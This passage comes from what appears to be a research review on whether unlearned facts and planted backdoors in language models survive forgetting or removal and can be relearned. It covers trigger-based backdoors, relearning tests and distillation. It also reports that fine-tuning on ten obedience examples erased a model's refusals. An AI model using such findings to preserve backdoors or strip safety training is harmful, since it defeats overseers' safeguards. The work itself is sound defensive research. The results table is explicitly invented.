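Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining does, and that these are easier to reverse, but they tested only one fine-tuned dataset. If they are right, a backdoor that researchers plant in 50 steps may be easier to erase than one that a model learned during pretraining. The result was also sensitive to a small flaw in the data. In an earlier version of the paper, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the unlearned birthdays. Most of that recovery disappeared once they removed the duplicates.

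To check that the test can find hidden knowledge, they built a model known to contain some. They taught it birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, then made it unlearn them with the first half frozen, so the stored facts stayed in place. Unlearning cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised accuracy back to 83%. A failure to recover facts is less conclusive than a success, since a model could store each fact in a different place. In a similar test on Llama 3.2 3B, *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts substantially restored the others.

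This design does not work for a single backdoor, because every triggered prompt teaches the same rule. A researcher could instead plant many backdoors with unrelated triggers and behaviours, let them all fade, retrain the model on half of them, and test the other half. The researcher would still need a never-taught control, because a model that learns to respond to one odd phrase may start responding to others.

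### Spurious forgetting

Deeb and Roger studied deliberate unlearning, but models can also lose access to knowledge when they train on something new. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this spurious forgetting. They argue that new training often leaves a model's knowledge of a task intact and damages only what they call task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

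In the most striking case Zheng and colleagues report, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of absolute obedience lowered its score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. They take this as a sign that the safety training had survived. However, the ten refusals might also have taught a model without any safety training to refuse, and training such a model on them for comparison would have settled the question.

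Their main experiment is more convincing because it uses independent facts. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At each stage, they took a copy of the model, trained it on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. The copy taken after 150 steps still scored nearly 100%, and the one taken at the end of the 62,500-step run scored 96%. The retraining was not especially brief, but it contained none of the answers in the test.

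Forgotten knowledge sometimes comes back without retraining on the old examples. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small model on facts about two sets of invented people, A and B. The answers for each set came from separate lists, so, for instance, no one in A had the same home town as anyone in B. They then trained the model only on new people with answers from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of A only declined slowly.

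Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model of memory. All questions about home towns have something in common, and α measures how much. To a first approximation, training on the new facts moves the internal state for every old fact in the same way:

rate of change of an old state ≈ −α × average error signal from the new facts

This shared shift raises the scores of the answers on B's list, so they outscore the answers from A even though the differences between the facts in A are almost intact. Because the network normalises its internal states to a fixed size, a large shared component leaves less room for the details that distinguish one new fact from another. Training therefore shrinks the shift once those details become useful. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up and cause lasting damage. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change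 in the scores of the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, with one exception. Old facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, but not when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, where the kind of product hints at the answer. Removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in that case too, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So a loss that continues throughout training can still be mostly suppression.

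English-only text leaves out German words, much as the new facts left out A's answers. Training on it might cause a similar shared shift, this time towards English, that hides the German switch long before training erases it. Such a shift might also help explain why some backdoors in the Llama replication came back during plain fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have tested either idea, and Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model.

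### Savings after ordinary forgetting

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of savings after natural forgetting. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B made-up facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", using three training histories for each fact. In the first, the model learned the fact. In the second, it saw both the name and the answer, but never together. In the third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. All three versions of the model then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 other new facts, with no reminders of the old ones.

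After 100 steps of this stream, Zhou retrained copies of each model on the original fact and tracked the log-odds of the right answer against seven alternatives. Across tests during the first 16 updates, the log-odds rose by an average of 0.177 more when the model had once learned the fact than when it had only seen the name and answer separately. Models that had learned a wrong answer had no such advantage, so practice with the question is unlikely to explain the difference. Previously learned facts reached a probability of 90% about 0.69 updates sooner, a reduction of 18% from the 3.7 to 4 updates that completely new facts needed.

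This is good evidence that natural forgetting can leave something behind, but what was left saved less than one update of retraining. The forgetting was also incomplete, as the model still favoured the learned facts by about 0.4 in log-odds when retraining began. The saving remained after two statistical adjustments for this preference, although both rely partly on extrapolation. It also stayed roughly the same size between steps 50 and 250, while the difference in the models' answers shrank and then grew again, so how well a model currently answers is a poor guide to how quickly it will relearn.

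Zhou had planned to compare the histories once their models gave equivalent answers, defined as a distance of less than 0.03 on a standard measure. But models with the same history and different random seeds were 0.040 apart, so not even they would have counted as equivalent. Anyone who wants to match faded models before a relearning test should first measure the distance between runs that differ only in their random seed.

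### Models that never had the behaviour

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, that models with the same outputs can have different weights. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until their output probabilities were almost identical, so the bilingual model would pass any test of unlearning Korean that looked only at its answers.

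But when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same oracle, was about as slow as the oracle. The same thing happened with models meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The imitators all learned from the same oracle, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

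Distillation means training a new model to imitate an existing one. Lee and colleagues also tried it after three ordinary unlearning methods, where no oracle is available, and the new models relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned ones. Some came close to a model trained on data filtered beforehand to remove the unwanted material. Distillation worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly. In the weakest arithmetic case, the unlearned model correctly solved only 62% of the problems it should still have been able to solve, compared with 80% for the best method.

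Starting from random weights takes a lot of computing, so they also tested a compromise that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old model to give up, and β sets the size of the noise. At its strongest, this method resisted relearning as well as full retraining on perfectly filtered data did, while using 60% to 80% as much compute. Shrinking the weights without adding noise could also be effective.

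*Deep Ignorance* (2025) likewise argues that filtering pretraining data builds in safeguards that resist tampering. But a filter can miss relevant text or remove too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared two filters for keeping biology out of a model trained on Wikipedia. One removed only biology articles, and the stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Steering what the model learns about biology into a designated set of weights gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either filter. A perfect control, a model never taught the behaviour, is much easier to make for a planted backdoor, because the researcher knows exactly which documents are poisoned.

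### Does natural forgetting erase more than targeted removal?

No published study seems to have directly compared natural forgetting with deliberate unlearning, and the existing figures can't replace such a comparison. Zhou's 18% is a saving in updates after partial natural forgetting, while Deeb and Roger's 88% is a ratio of accuracies after deliberate unlearning. The two studies also used different models, facts and retraining.

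There are reasons to expect natural forgetting to remove more of a backdoor than targeted removal does. Targeted removal can succeed by changing only what the model writes after the trigger. Once the model writes English there with high probability, the gradient from the removal examples almost vanishes, and the rest of the backdoor can remain. Weight decay continues even when the gradient is small, and combining it with clean training resembles the damage and repair in Lee and colleagues' method. This argument applies only to long runs, because weight decay has almost no effect in short ones.

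Over short runs, natural forgetting may be just as shallow. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the model lost most of its accuracy in 150 steps but almost none of its knowledge. Training on clean text could also suppress the output without changing the weights that respond to a rare trigger. Removal examples activate those weights, so they may change the response itself.

Targeted removal also has no single typical depth. In Zhu and colleagues' retraining test, the backdoor came back far more strongly after one treatment than after another, although both had brought the ASR close to zero. Depth can also depend on the model's history. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B the same training stages in different orders before unlearning. The order affected whether the model forgot paraphrases too or only the wording that the unlearning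 had targeted. Forgetting paraphrases is a different kind of depth from resisting relearning, but this result is another reason to start both treatments from the same model.

An experiment to settle the question would need four models. Two start from the same poisoned model, and one of them trains on clean data while the other goes through targeted removal, until both have the same low ASR and give the backdoor's output about the same average log probability. The other two start from a never-taught model and go through exactly the same two treatments. All four then train on the same few triggered examples, each with a new optimiser. These numbers are invented:

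| Treatment | Steps to 50% ASR, once poisoned | Steps to 50% ASR, never taught | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 30 | 40 | 25% |
| Targeted removal | 12 | 48 | 75% |

In this example, targeted removal would have left much more of the backdoor behind. Each treatment needs its own control model that was never taught the backdoor, because removal examples teach even a clean model to ignore the trigger, which can slow its learning of the backdoor later. Clean training is also likely to take far longer to reach the same attack success rate, and the extra steps could change how quickly a model learns.

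The learning rate for relearning should be low enough that the never-taught models need dozens of steps, since a difference of less than one step is hard to measure. Repeating the test at several rates would show whether the ranking depends on the rate. Another control model could learn to switch to German on a different trigger, to separate memory of the original trigger from general practice at switching languages. Testing a model after targeted removal and then long clean training would show whether clean training eventually erases what removal had only suppressed.
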